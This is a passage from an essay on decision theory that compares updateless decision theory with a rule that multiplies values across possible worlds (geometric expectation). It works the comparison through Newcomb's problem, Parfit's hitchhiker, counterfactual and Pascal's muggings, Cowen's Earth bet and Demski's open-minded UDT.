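This difference disappears if we choose the worlds badly. Suppose the worlds were "box B is full" and "box B is empty", each with a fixed probability. Taking both boxes would then leave the agent $1,000 richer in each world, so it would score higher whether we average or multiply, at any level of wealth. This is the causal theorist's calculation, and it ignores the policy's effect on the box. The product rule uses the same exponent for a world under every policy, so the policy must not affect how likely a world is. "The predictor is wrong" meets this condition, but "box B is empty" doesn't,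 because the policy affects what is in the box. Dai's design meets it automatically, because each possible universe is a program whose text stays the same whatever the agent decides. The agent's output affects only what happens when the program runs.

In other presentations of decision theory, the probabilities vary with the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the value of studying for a test depends on the probability of passing *if* one studies. We could treat Newcomb's problem similarly and give the full box a probability of 99% under one policy and 1% under the other. The two scores would stay the same. But an outcome could then be possible under one policy and impossible under another, and it would no longer be clear which policies that outcome should block.

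### The hitchhiker's two zeros

Suppose that in Parfit's hitchhiker, dying in the desert is worth zero and reaching the city without paying is worth $1,000,000, the same difference that Yudkowsky and Soares use. If the driver never misjudges anyone, the only possible world is one in which she is right. A hitchhiker whose policy is to pay reaches the city and ends with $999,000, while one whose policy is to refuse dies and ends with zero. The product rule therefore recommends paying, as UDT does.

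If we had instead treated "left in the desert" as a world with a fixed positive probability, that world would have been worth zero under both policies, so both would have scored zero, even though this driver never leaves an honest hitchhiker behind.

With a driver who is right 99% of the time about honest and dishonest hitchhikers alike, there are two worlds.

| Policy | Driver right (0.99) | Driver wrong (0.01) | Ordinary average | Geometric expectation |
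|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | $999,000 | $0 | $989,010 | $0 |
| Refuse in the city | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Both policies score zero under the product rule, so the rule gives the hitchhiker no reason to prefer a 1% risk of death to a 99% risk. In the mugging, an agent with $100 could avoid the zero by refusing to pay, but the hitchhiker risks death under either policy.

The tie remains even after the rescue. A hitchhiker that updates knows at the cash machine that it is alive, so it keeps its $1,000. An updateless hitchhiker that multiplies values across worlds still counts the zero-value world where the driver mistook its honest promise for a lie and drove off. It is therefore indifferent about paying her. If it breaks ties by keeping the money, the driver will usually detect this and leave it to die.

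The tie depends on the chance that the driver misjudges an honest hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares specify only that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she catches 99% of liars but never mistakes an honest person for one, a policy of paying always leads to the city and scores $999,000, while a policy of refusing still scores zero because it usually ends in death. Similarly, an agent with empty pockets would take only box B if Newcomb's predictor made mistakes only about people who take both. But if the driver misjudges even one honest hitchhiker in a billion, both of the hitchhiker's policies score zero and the product rule gives no answer.

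This is a serious failure, since almost everyone would rather face a 1% risk of death than a 99% risk. Preferring the policy with the smaller chance of zero would fix it, and so would giving death a tiny positive value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) instead measures gains from a fallback policy.

### Refusing before the toss

An updateful agent keeps its $100 because it has learned that the coin landed tails. An agent with the same $100 that follows the product rule also refuses to pay, but it is as updateless as Dai's agent and doesn't use the result of the toss. Before the toss, with both worlds still in the product, it scores paying at zero and refusing at $100, and Omega's request changes neither score.

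Nesov's contract imposes a $1,000 forfeit for refusing Omega. An updateful expected-value agent would sign it before the toss. Without the contract, that agent refuses Omega after tails, and so acts against the plan it would have paid to enforce. The agent that multiplies would not sign, because after tails it would have to either hand over its last $100 or owe $1,000. It wants neither outcome, before or after the toss, so refusing Omega does not go against any earlier plan.

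Giving each agent another $100 also tells them apart. The updateful agent still refuses, because Omega asks after the coin has landed tails, when the only choice left is between $200 and $100. It would refuse even if it multiplied across the worlds it still thought possible, since only one remains. The updateless agent that multiplies refuses or pays depending on how close it is to ruin, and with the extra $100 it pays, because it scores paying at about $1,010 and refusing at $200.

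This consistency also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that one should act as though one had made any commitment worth making. An agent that multiplies and has $100 can accept the argument and still refuse to pay, because it would not commit itself to paying. They also expect a correct decision theory to recommend its own use, and object that causal decision theory recommends that its followers stop using it in future dilemmas. Some causal theorists accept this and reply that changing one's approach over time is not irrational. The agent that multiplies does not need that reply here, because if it could program a successor to play Nesov's game with the same $100, it would program one that refuses.

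If the agent heard about the game in advance, though, it could do better than refuse by buying insurance. Suppose an insurer would give it $2 if the coin lands tails in return for a payment if the coin lands heads. The agent could then pay Omega and still have $2 in the mugged world. It would promise up to $5,100 of its prize for this, since that would leave $5,000 in the rewarded world, and 2 × 5,000 equals the 100 × 100 from refusing. For $10 on tails it would promise up to $9,100. An insurer that maximizes expected money would gladly accept either deal. The insurance is expensive, but buying it is consistent with everything else the agent does, and both sides prefer the trade to no trade at any price between what the insurer pays on tails and the agent's maximum.

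In Nesov's story there is no time for insurance, and Omega announces the result before the agent knows there is a game, so someone has to reconstruct the prior the agent should use. Demski observes in *In defense of open minded UDT* that we can usually take the description of Newcomb's problem at face value as a prior, whereas in the mugging we have to put back the even chance of heads that Omega's announcement removed. This reconstruction is especially delicate for an agent that multiplies, because adding even a very unlikely world can change its decision. The $101.01 threshold assumes exactly two worlds, and Nesov's stipulation that nothing else depends on the answer justifies that. Without the stipulation, if handing over the money carried a one-in-a-billion chance of total ruin and refusing carried no such risk, even a millionaire who follows the product rule would refuse.

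### When the second box is transparent

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, separates the effects of updating and multiplying even more sharply. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people think an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Causal and evidential theorists agree, because the agent can already see the million and box A contains another $1,000.

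Now take an agent with no other money that follows the product rule, and let the predictor again be right 99% of the time. The agent can adopt the policy of leaving A behind if B is full and taking A if B is empty. When the predictor is right, it gets $1,000,000. When she is wrong, it sees an empty box B and takes the $1,000 from A. No world is left at zero, and the score is

1,000,000^0.99 × 1,000^0.01 ≈ $933,000.

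A policy of always taking both boxes still scores about $1,072, so the agent leaves box A even when both boxes in front of it are full.

| Agent with no other money | Box B opaque | Both boxes visibly full |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | takes both | takes both |
| Evidential decision theorist | takes only B | takes both |
| Updateless, averages | takes only B | takes only B |
| Updateless, multiplies | takes both | takes only B |

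The last agent does the opposite of the evidential theorist in both versions. Updating can't be why it takes both opaque boxes, because it would then take both transparent ones too, where the evidence that box B is full could hardly be stronger. Seeing into box B raises its score from $1,072 to $933,000, because it can take box A when the predictor has mistakenly left box B empty. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential theorists would pay for a blindfold in the transparent case, because they know they would take both boxes if they saw that box B was full.

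Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaving A behind in this variant as precisely equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In both cases the agent gives up $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 if the other party predicts that it will do so. The two problems are the same for agents that average. If death counts as zero and life as $1,000,000, every payoff in the transparent problem is $1,000 higher than the corresponding payoff for the hitchhiker, and adding $1,000 to every payoff does not change which average is higher. But for an agent that multiplies, the extra $1,000 turns a tie at zero into a preference for giving up the money by a factor of about 870.

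## Spring 2024: all-or-nothing bets and a zero that nothing can outweigh

An agent with exactly $100 refuses to pay Omega however large the prize, because paying would leave it with nothing in the mugged world. Such a refusal is easier to sympathize with when everyone's life is at stake. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a bet of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical after checking that the two Earths would not interact. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would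 end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The bet came up again when a court sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, passed on a report that the judge had called him a man "willing to flip a coin" over life on Earth. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* appeared on LessWrong about three weeks later, in April. Its author, who signs as A.H., used Cowen's bet as one of several cases for and against multiplying, and came out ambivalent. A.H. also posted the essay on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, as *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?*

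### The Earth and the last thousand people

If the Earth is worth 1, accepting the bet has an ordinary average of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so an expected-value agent accepts and keeps playing. After ten rounds it has a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise has nothing, for an average of 1.22. Under the product rule, accepting even once scores 2^0.51 × 0^0.49 = 0. A.H. says refusing fits their intuitions better.

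An agent that multiplies would refuse Cowen's coin toss even if 48% of the Earth's value survived a loss, so its refusal there does not depend on the zero. The zero does make a difference when the chance of losing is tiny. Suppose the agent had a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing the Earth and would otherwise gain a second one. It would still refuse if a loss left nothing, but if a thousandth of the Earth's value survived, it would score the bet at almost exactly 2 and accept. Someone who intuitively rejects Cowen's coin toss could still accept the one-in-a-trillion bet, even if a loss left nothing.

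A.H. stipulates that there is no other life in the universe, and an agent that multiplies needs to know this. It would accept Cowen's bet if life elsewhere were worth slightly more than 24 Earths regardless of the outcome. An expected-value agent can ignore distant life that its choice doesn't affect. A.H. reports a criticism by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who adapts Derek Parfit's complaint that people who value the average quality of all lives might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. Similarly, an agent that multiplies might have to study distant galaxies before making a decision that affects only people on Earth. A.H. does not find this absurd, and points out that an expected-value agent with a curved utility function has the same problem. That is a fair reply, but whether the agent refuses Cowen's bet still depends on how much life elsewhere is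 worth.

In another of A.H.'s cases, only 1,000 people remain, and they must choose between two lotteries. Lottery A gives a 51% chance that everyone lives and a 49% chance that everyone dies. In lottery B, only 500 people, chosen at random, live. Lottery A saves 510 people on average and gives each person a 51% chance of living, compared with 50% under B. People choosing in their own interest, without knowing whether they would be among the 500, would therefore vote for A. Under the product rule, A scores zero and B scores 500. A.H. doesn't think B is obviously wrong.

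B has some appeal, but an expected-value agent can account for it. If humanity's continuation is worth more than about 20 lives on top of the survivors' own, averaging also favors B. B loses its appeal if we change the odds. Suppose A gave a 99% chance that everyone lives, and B saved one person for certain. The product rule would still favor B, although each person's chance of living is 99% under A and 0.1% under B. Garrabrant's nested rule, which averages each person's prospects before multiplying across people, favors A in both versions. In A.H.'s original case, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.50 under this rule, because no one's *expected* value is zero.

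### The price of a Pascal's mugging

In a Pascal's mugging, someone asks for a modest sum in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. An expected-value agent pays if the reward is large enough, however small the chance. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper on choice under uncertainty, treats this "Pascalian fanaticism" as a fault in the usual justification for maximizing expected value, and looks for a justification that applies in ordinary cases but not in Pascal's muggings.

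A.H. works out when an agent that multiplies would pay. Suppose the agent has W, wins a prize G with probability *p*, and otherwise loses L. It accepts when

G > W × (W/(W − L))^((1 − *p*)/*p*) − W.

To put numbers to this, take an agent with $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

| Possible loss | Prize needed by an agent that averages | Prize needed by an agent that multiplies |
|---|---|---|
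| $10 | $9,990 | about $23 million |
| $100 | $99,900 | about $5 × 10^48 |
| $500 | $499,500 | about $5 × 10^303 |
| $1,000 | $999,000 | no prize is enough |

A Pascal's mugger can still succeed against an agent that multiplies, as A.H. acknowledges, but only by asking for a small share of the agent's wealth or promising an absurdly large sum.

Defenders of averaging usually answer Pascal's muggers by giving utility an upper bound, which caps how much any reward can be worth. A.H. objects that this works only if the agent is already fairly near the bound. If life could still become a million times better, a mugger can still promise a great deal, and A.H. thinks that denying this possibility shows a lack of imagination. The product rule needs no bound, because each doubling of the prize raises the score by the same small factor. This seems to be a real advantage, and it does not depend on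 the zero veto, since the agent in the first three rows of the table would still have something if it lost.

### Paying almost everything to remove a tiny risk

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, and the product rule violates one of them, *continuity*, if a value can be zero. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be better than B, though it may need to make C extremely unlikely, and that some other gamble between them be worse than B. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical monograph that defends the axioms, gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. If death is worth zero, an agent that multiplies has these preferences, because any gamble that includes death scores zero and so can't be better than getting one candy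 bar for certain.

The monograph usually tests a preference by asking whether someone could exploit it. In a money pump, an exploiter offers a series of trades, each of which the agent has reason to accept, and the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. For continuity, the monograph finds only what it calls almost a money pump. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it all, which gives it a score of zero. If an exploiter offers to remove the risk for $999.99, the agent accepts, because one cent for certain scores higher than zero. This is not pure exploitation, since the agent does get a real reduction in risk, but it gives up nearly all its money for a change that almost certainly makes no difference. The monograph concedes that a rule against such trades may be less compelling than a rule against ordinary money pumps. In the comments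 on A.H.'s essay, a reader went further, arguing that the case persuades only those who already accept a weaker form of continuity. That may be right, but paying $999.99 to remove so small a risk still seems like a bad choice.

The strict independence axiom also fails when an outcome is worth zero, because adding a chance of that outcome to two others can erase the agent's preference between them. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 5 and C is worth zero. The agent prefers A to B, but adding even a one-in-a-million chance of C to each makes both gambles score zero. A.H. agreed with a commenter that multiplying does not by itself lead to violations of independence. This is true if every value is positive, but a zero can turn a strict preference into a tie, though it never reverses one.

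*Money-Pump Arguments* converts ties of this kind into money pumps. The agent prefers 10 to 5, and would still prefer 9 to 5 after paying a small fee. Adding the chance of C to all three turns them into gambles. The gamble with 10 should beat the gamble with 9, since it is at least as good in every outcome and usually better. Since the gambles with 10 and 5 tie, the gamble with 5 should also beat the one with 9. This reverses the preference for 9 over 5, which lets an exploiter charge the agent for trades.

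An agent that multiplies escapes this argument only because it doesn't prefer the gamble with 10 to the gamble with 9. All three score zero, just as every policy did under the threat of the asteroid. This is a worse fault than being open to exploitation by a clever trader, because the agent has no preference even though it can see that the gamble with 9 would leave it no better off in any world and worse off in most.

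### Two kinds of fanaticism

A.H. argues that the two ways of combining values have matching faults. An agent that averages values is fanatical about pursuing very high ones, and an agent that multiplies them is fanatical about avoiding any at or near zero. Each will accept an almost certain loss, and A.H. thinks neither is better.

The match is not exact, because for any particular prize there is a probability below which an expected-value agent stops paying. It won't give up $1 for a trillion dollars if the chance is less than about one in a trillion, so the mugger has to keep raising the offer. An agent that multiplies won't tolerate any chance of a zero, however small, and that zero can be as ordinary as an empty bank account, with no need for astronomical quantities.

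The true counterpart of zero is an infinite prize, because the logarithm of zero counts as minus infinity. If an expected-value agent assigned infinite value to an outcome, every policy with any chance of that outcome would tie for first, just as every policy with any chance of zero ties for last under the product rule. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that the mathematics of expected value "works really nicely as long as all the numbers are finite", and that he no longer knew what framework to use for infinite utility.

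A commenter on A.H.'s essay proposed ruling out both outcomes that an agent must avoid no matter what and outcomes that it must obtain no matter what. The commenter argued that a lottery between the two makes no sense under any method of averaging, and that allowing only one kind would be arbitrary. A.H. replied that the point of looking at other methods was to describe attitudes that expected utility cannot, including the wish to avoid something no matter what. That is a good reason to study the veto, but not to adopt it. Expected-value agents can exclude infinite prizes and still assign a value to every outcome anyone has experienced, whereas an agent that multiplies values can avoid the difficulty only by assigning bankruptcy or death a value slightly above zero.

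### Repeated bets and shared bets

One of A.H.'s arguments for multiplying is about repeating the same bet with whatever you have left. In an example A.H. takes from the physicist Ole Peters, a fair coin multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average gain per toss is 5%, but one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per toss. If you start with $100 and play 100 times, your average final wealth is about $13,150, but with 50 heads and 50 tails you end up with 52 cents. The average is high because of a few very lucky sequences, and you have only a 14% chance of finishing ahead.

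Wealth here could be anything that grows by multiplication, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which utility itself behaves this way. Expected utility rises 5% per round, but almost every gambler's utility eventually falls by about 5% per round. According to the paper, the positive average misleads the individual because it includes the winnings of infinitely many other gamblers, which the individual can't access.

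This argument also supports the zero veto when the bets never stop. If each round carries any fixed chance of ruin, ruin is eventually certain, and no earlier winnings can prevent it. But the argument supports the veto only weakly when the number of rounds is limited. With a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per round, someone who plays ten times faces a total risk of about one in 100,000, and a large enough gain could reasonably justify that risk.

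Counterfactual mugging involves a single toss, so it resembles Peters's coin even less. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, dismiss the average over "imagined parallel universes" as a fiction when only a single system exists. But an updateless agent chooses its policy by weighing such alternatives, and growth within one history doesn't determine how to combine them.

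People who can share their winnings have good reason to accept bets they would refuse alone. Peters and Adamou model resources that grow at an average rate μ with random fluctuations of size σ. In the long run, someone on their own grows at the rate

μ − σ²/2,

while each member of a group of N who pool everything and divide it equally after every step grows at

μ − σ²/(2N).

Pooling leaves the average growth rate unchanged but reduces the fluctuations that hold back long-run growth. The same happens with Peters's coin if each person tosses their own coin and the group shares equally after each round.

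| People sharing | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| Very many | close to +5.0% |

Three people are enough to turn a losing game into a winning one. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) likewise finds that a small group that keeps sharing its wealth can grow at roughly the rate given by the ordinary average, which would otherwise take an exponentially large number of separate gamblers.

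A.H. counts pooling as an argument against using the geometric expectation. If everyone in a large group judged the coin this way and declined to play, they would all end up poorer than if they had judged it by the average and shared the results. This is true if each person considers only their own toss. But if they apply the geometric expectation to their share of the pool, they will accept the bet once at least three of them take part. As with the coin that paid either a cent or $100, the answer depends on whether one applies the geometric expectation to the payoffs of a single bet or to the amounts people end up with.

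Sharing doesn't remove the zero veto. Suppose 1,000 people each stake everything on an independent bet with a 99% chance of doubling their money and a 1% chance of losing it all. If they pool the results, each can expect to finish with about 1.98 times the original stake. But the probability that all 1,000 lose is 10^−2000, and because that is not zero, they must refuse under the product rule. The Earth bet can be pooled only if other Earths exist and can share their winnings.

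### Does the rule only relabel values?

The sharpest exchange under A.H.'s essay was about the word "utility". A commenter pointed out that the standard approach starts with an agent's consistent preferences and constructs a utility function from them, defined as the function whose ordinary expectation those preferences maximize. On this definition, it is confused to recommend maximizing the geometric expectation of utility, because utility is whatever the agent maximizes on average. An agent that appears to multiply values has a utility function equal to their logarithm.

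A.H. answered that the essay uses "utility" to mean how good an outcome is, and added a footnote to the EA Forum version to make this clear. A.H. finds it strange to say that two people who agree about the value of every outcome have different values just because one averages and the other multiplies.

The commenter then imagined writing down values for a robot that would act on their behalf. They would first ask how the robot was going to combine the values, then choose them accordingly. So the values and the averaging method are not really separate choices, and it is simpler to settle on ordinary averaging and put everything else into the values.

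*Exceeding Expectations* lends A.H. some support. Even if the value of saving lives is directly proportional to their number, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require an agent to be indifferent between saving five for certain and a 50% chance of saving ten. The axioms guarantee only that *some* utility function represents the agent's choices, and this need not be the number of lives saved. People who agree about how good outcomes are can therefore disagree about how much risk to accept. But the robot's owner can grant all of this and still write the chosen attitude to risk into the numbers.

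Another commenter suggested multiplying when the numbers measure wealth, since halving one's money is about as bad as doubling it is good, and averaging when they measure welfare or strength of desire, which can be negative. This is sensible, but an expected-value agent with logarithmic utility for money would make the same choices. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a 2025 post that rebuilds Garrabrant's theory step by step, calls it confusing that anyone would want to maximize the logarithm of something they value, unless they think of themselves as several parties bargaining.

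A.H.'s best reply to the robot example was that some preferences cannot be expressed through the choice of values alone. If the robot must avoid an outcome no matter what, its owner can give that outcome a value of zero and tell the robot to multiply, but no finite value will have this effect if the robot averages. A.H. also cited Garrabrant's *geometric rationality is not vnm rational*, which openly rejects the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but conceded that the preference for randomizing comes from the nested rule and not from multiplying alone.

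StrivingForLegibility's proof implies that, for the simple product rule, the relabelling objection succeeds wherever all values are positive. An agent that averages logarithms can therefore be cautious about large bets, resist Pascal's muggers and refuse Cowen's coin toss, even if it counts the loss of the Earth as a very small positive value. Only the veto and the ties require actual zeros, whose treatment can't be relabelled.

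### Letting a tiny number shrink

A.H. offers a repair for the ties, calling it "a bit hacky". Replace every zero with a small positive number ε, compare two policies by the ratio of their scores, and see what happens to the ratio as ε shrinks toward zero. If *z* is the total probability of the worlds that a policy leaves at zero, and R is the product of the other worlds' values, each raised to the power of its probability, the policy's score becomes

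ε^*z* × R.

The ratio of two policies' scores is ε^(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × R₁/R₂. If the first policy has the smaller chance of zero, the exponent of ε is negative and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, whatever R₁ and R₂ are. If the chances of zero are equal, ε cancels and only R₁/R₂ is left. The agent therefore chooses the policy with the lowest chance of zero and uses the values of the remaining worlds only to break ties.

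A.H. did not try this on Nesov's problem or its relatives, but the results follow directly.

| Case | Chance of zero under each policy | Exact product rule | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, driver 99% accurate | pay 1%, refuse 99% | tie | pays |
| Doctor, one disease 99% likely | treat likely disease 1%, treat the other 99% | tie | treats likely disease |
| Mugging, agent with $100 | pay 50%, refuse 0% | refuses | refuses |
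| Newcomb's problem, no other money | only B 1%, both boxes 0% | takes both | takes both |
| Cowen's second Earth | accept 49%, refuse 0% | refuses | refuses |

The hitchhiker now has a reason to pay, even at the cash machine, and therefore has a 99% chance of surviving. The repair also restores strict independence. If two gambles have the same one-in-a-million chance of zero and otherwise give 10 and 5, the agent prefers the one that gives 10.

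Continuity still fails, and the repair doesn't change any decision where one policy avoids zero entirely, as in the mugging and Newcomb's problem.

These decisions depend on letting ε shrink to zero, and fixing it at a small positive value can reverse them. If the agent with $100 counted having nothing as having one cent, it would pay Omega for any prize above $999,900. If it counted nothing as a hundredth of a cent, the prize would have to exceed about $100 million. In Newcomb's problem, almost any fixed positive value would make the agent take only box B.

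The repaired rule gives a definite answer to someone who counts death as zero, but it would require them to choose the policy with the lowest risk of death every time, even if the difference were one in a trillion and the safer policy made every surviving world miserable. Their quality of life would affect the choice only when policies carried exactly the same risk of death, which almost never happens in practice.

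## August 2024: repeated muggings and how much one world gives up for another

In the cases so far, Omega asks once for a fixed sum, so the agent can only pay or refuse. *In defense of open minded UDT*, which Demski posted on August 12, 2024, describes a mugging that repeats. You give Omega $100 after the coin lands tails, and a week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. In the third week you ask how long this will go on, and Omega answers that it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week that you would have paid on tails.

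Ordinary UDT pays every time. A single toss still gives only two worlds, and apart from discounting, every payment adds the same $4,950 to the expected value. Demski assumes that you can afford the payments and that every dollar is worth the same, but discounts later dollars to keep the endless sums finite. Demski still expects many readers to lose confidence, since by the hundredth week you have given away $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never came about.

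Some readers had no such doubts. One was happy to keep paying for fifty years. At one request a week, that would cost $260,000 on tails and bring in $26 million on heads. Another saw no difference between this case and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a regular payment. Demski later accepted that the story persuades only people who already share the intuition.

For those who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π that the agent does not know in advance. The rewarded world is then mathematically impossible, whereas with the coin it was possible but did not happen. A reader who would pay every week in the coin version leaned toward never paying in the digit version.

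### Lizard World

Demski's better argument is that although a decision problem usually comes with a suitable prior, a real agent has to learn which problem it faces. To learn this, it must start with a broad prior that includes many strange possibilities, and UDT never drops any of them.

In Demski's example, the prior gives a 50% chance each to Earth and Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake and give a large reward to anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. The lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, so they make an exception for it. With Nesov's amounts and a single request, paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average if the agent is on Earth. UDT therefore refuses to pay on Earth if the lizards' reward is above $4,950, even if the agent has lived on Earth for years and has never seen a lizard offer anything.

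A commenter asked whether other decision theories have the same problem, since an ordinary Bayesian might start with a high probability that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that the problem is worse for UDT, because an updateful agent can revise that probability in light of evidence, while UDT gives Lizard World the same weight whatever the evidence. This is a good reply for most strange hypotheses, though a god who acts only after people die leaves them little evidence.

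Another commenter suggested that worlds with the opposite incentive might cancel out the lizards, much as readers had argued about No-mega in 2009. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. With a broad prior, an updateless agent would probably still face many situations where imaginary worlds influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

### Learning late, and revising the prior

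Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. Let Pₜ be the beliefs the agent would have at time *t* if it had updated on everything it had seen. The condition requires the agent at time *t* to follow UDT using the earlier beliefs P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) may lag behind *t* but must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent's prior is always ten weeks out of date. If Omega keeps using one coin, the agent pays for the first ten weeks and then stops, because by the eleventh its prior includes the fact that the coin landed tails. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because its prior never includes the latest toss. Demski wants an agent to learn slowly enough to pay in this second case. An agent with no lag would be fully updateful and would never pay.

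Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a true requirement of rationality, and has an imaginary opponent raise the objections to it. The opponent argues that an agent that updates, however late, will want to change itself into one that doesn't, and that UDT departs from the best play in its own world only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior need not be a good one. An agent that can see how much nonsense a broad prior contains may prefer not to be bound by it.

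The "open-minded" in Demski's title comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a proposal about agents who have failed to think of something. The paper illustrates the proposal with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy. The opponent keeps going if Alice would respond by swerving, and swerves otherwise. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she alone swerves, and nothing if only the opponent swerves, so her best policy is never to swerve.

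Now suppose Alice realizes that some drivers never swerve only after her opponent keeps going. A *closed-minded* updateless agent would ignore this and drive on. An *open-minded* one asks what prior probability it should have given such drivers had it thought of them, and switches to the policy that this revised prior favors. With these payoffs, Alice should swerve if that probability is above one in ten. She still averages over both kinds of driver as if the game had not begun, so she has not updated in the usual sense.

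A normal opponent can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by keeping going on purpose, so that she thinks of the reckless drivers and swerves. She then loses 1, when she would otherwise have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that resists this exploitation, but they prefer the exploitable one because it gives the best policy according to the revised prior.

An agent that multiplies is much easier to exploit in this way. If we add 10 to Alice's payoffs, a crash is worth zero, swerving alone is worth 9, and the best outcome is worth 10. If Alice gives any probability to a driver who never swerves, a policy of driving on scores zero and a policy of swerving scores 9. The opponent therefore only needs her to give some probability to such a driver, and no longer has to persuade her that reckless drivers are reasonably common.

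Demski applies open-mindedness to doubts about the prior as well as to new possibilities. Suppose we knew exactly what humans value and could build an AI that follows UDT, but we were unsure which of two priors was ours. We would want the AI to find out which was right rather than keep averaging over both. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use.

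### $500 and five requests

Demski's other approach, which Garrabrant and a researcher who signs as Diffractor had both suggested to him, treats the agent's choice as a bargain. The prior is divided into *hypotheses*, which act as the parties and agree on a policy by some method such as Nash bargaining. They can agree to give up $100 in one world for $10,000 in another without agreeing to make the same trade no matter how many times it is offered.

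In an example from a footnote to *In defense of open minded UDT*, an agent starts with $500 and Omega will come five times, using the same coin toss each time. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. The last two columns below are additions to Demski's figures.

| Payments | Rewarded world | Mugged world | Product | Geometric expectation | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
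| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $2,049 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $2,480 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $2,470 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $2,012 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $25,250 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an expected-value agent pays all five times. The decision not to pay a third time is close, because a third payment would raise wealth in the rewarded world by 49% and cut wealth in the mugged world by a third, lowering the product of the two by less than 1%.

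The zero veto rules out only the fifth payment. The agent stops after two, with $300 left, because each further $100 is a larger share of what remains in the mugged world. An expected-value agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also pay twice, so a bargain between worlds is one way to justify the payments but is not required.

The agent doesn't need to know how many requests are coming. If it treated each one as the last, and compared the products before and after paying, it would still pay twice and then stop, however many more requests followed. The product also doesn't depend on which two requests the agent accepts, so it could refuse three times and then pay twice. It could even have settled the number of payments before the toss. So although the agent pays only some of the time, it has not gradually come to accept that the coin landed tails, as Eventual Learning would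 require.

### The share that one world gives up

Demski gives only the table, but the general rule is easy to derive. Let W be the agent's starting wealth, L the size of each payment, G the size of each reward, and *p* the probability of the rewarded world. If the agent makes *x* payments, the logarithm of its score is

p ln(W + Gx) + (1 − p) ln(W − Lx).

Suppose *x* need not be a whole number. The score is highest where a slightly larger *x* would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

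pG/(W + Gx) = (1 − p)L/(W − Lx).

Multiplying out gives GLx = pGW − (1 − p)LW, and dividing by GW gives

Lx/W = p − (1 − p)L/G.

The left side is the share of its wealth that the agent gives up in the mugged world. This is Kelly's formula for the fraction of capital to stake on a bet that pays G for every L at risk. For Kelly's own gambler, with *p* = 0.6 and L = G, it gives the 20% stake. With Demski's numbers, it gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 49.5%, or $247.50 of the $500. That equals 2.475 payments, so two and three payments score almost the same.

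The table below gives the share for several prizes and probabilities.

| Reward for each $100 paid | Rewarded world 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 0% | 4.5% | 80.9% |
| $200 | 0% | 25% | 85% |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | 49.5% | 89.9% |
| $1,000,000 | 9.99% | 49.995% | 89.999% |

The geometric agent always gives up a share of what it has in the mugged world that is smaller than *p*, the probability of the rewarded world, however large the prize. At even odds, that means less than half. An expected-value agent gives up nothing when *p* is below L/(G + L) and everything when *p* is above it. The geometric agent starts paying at the same threshold, so as long as Omega accepts small amounts, the two agents agree on whether to pay and differ only on how much.

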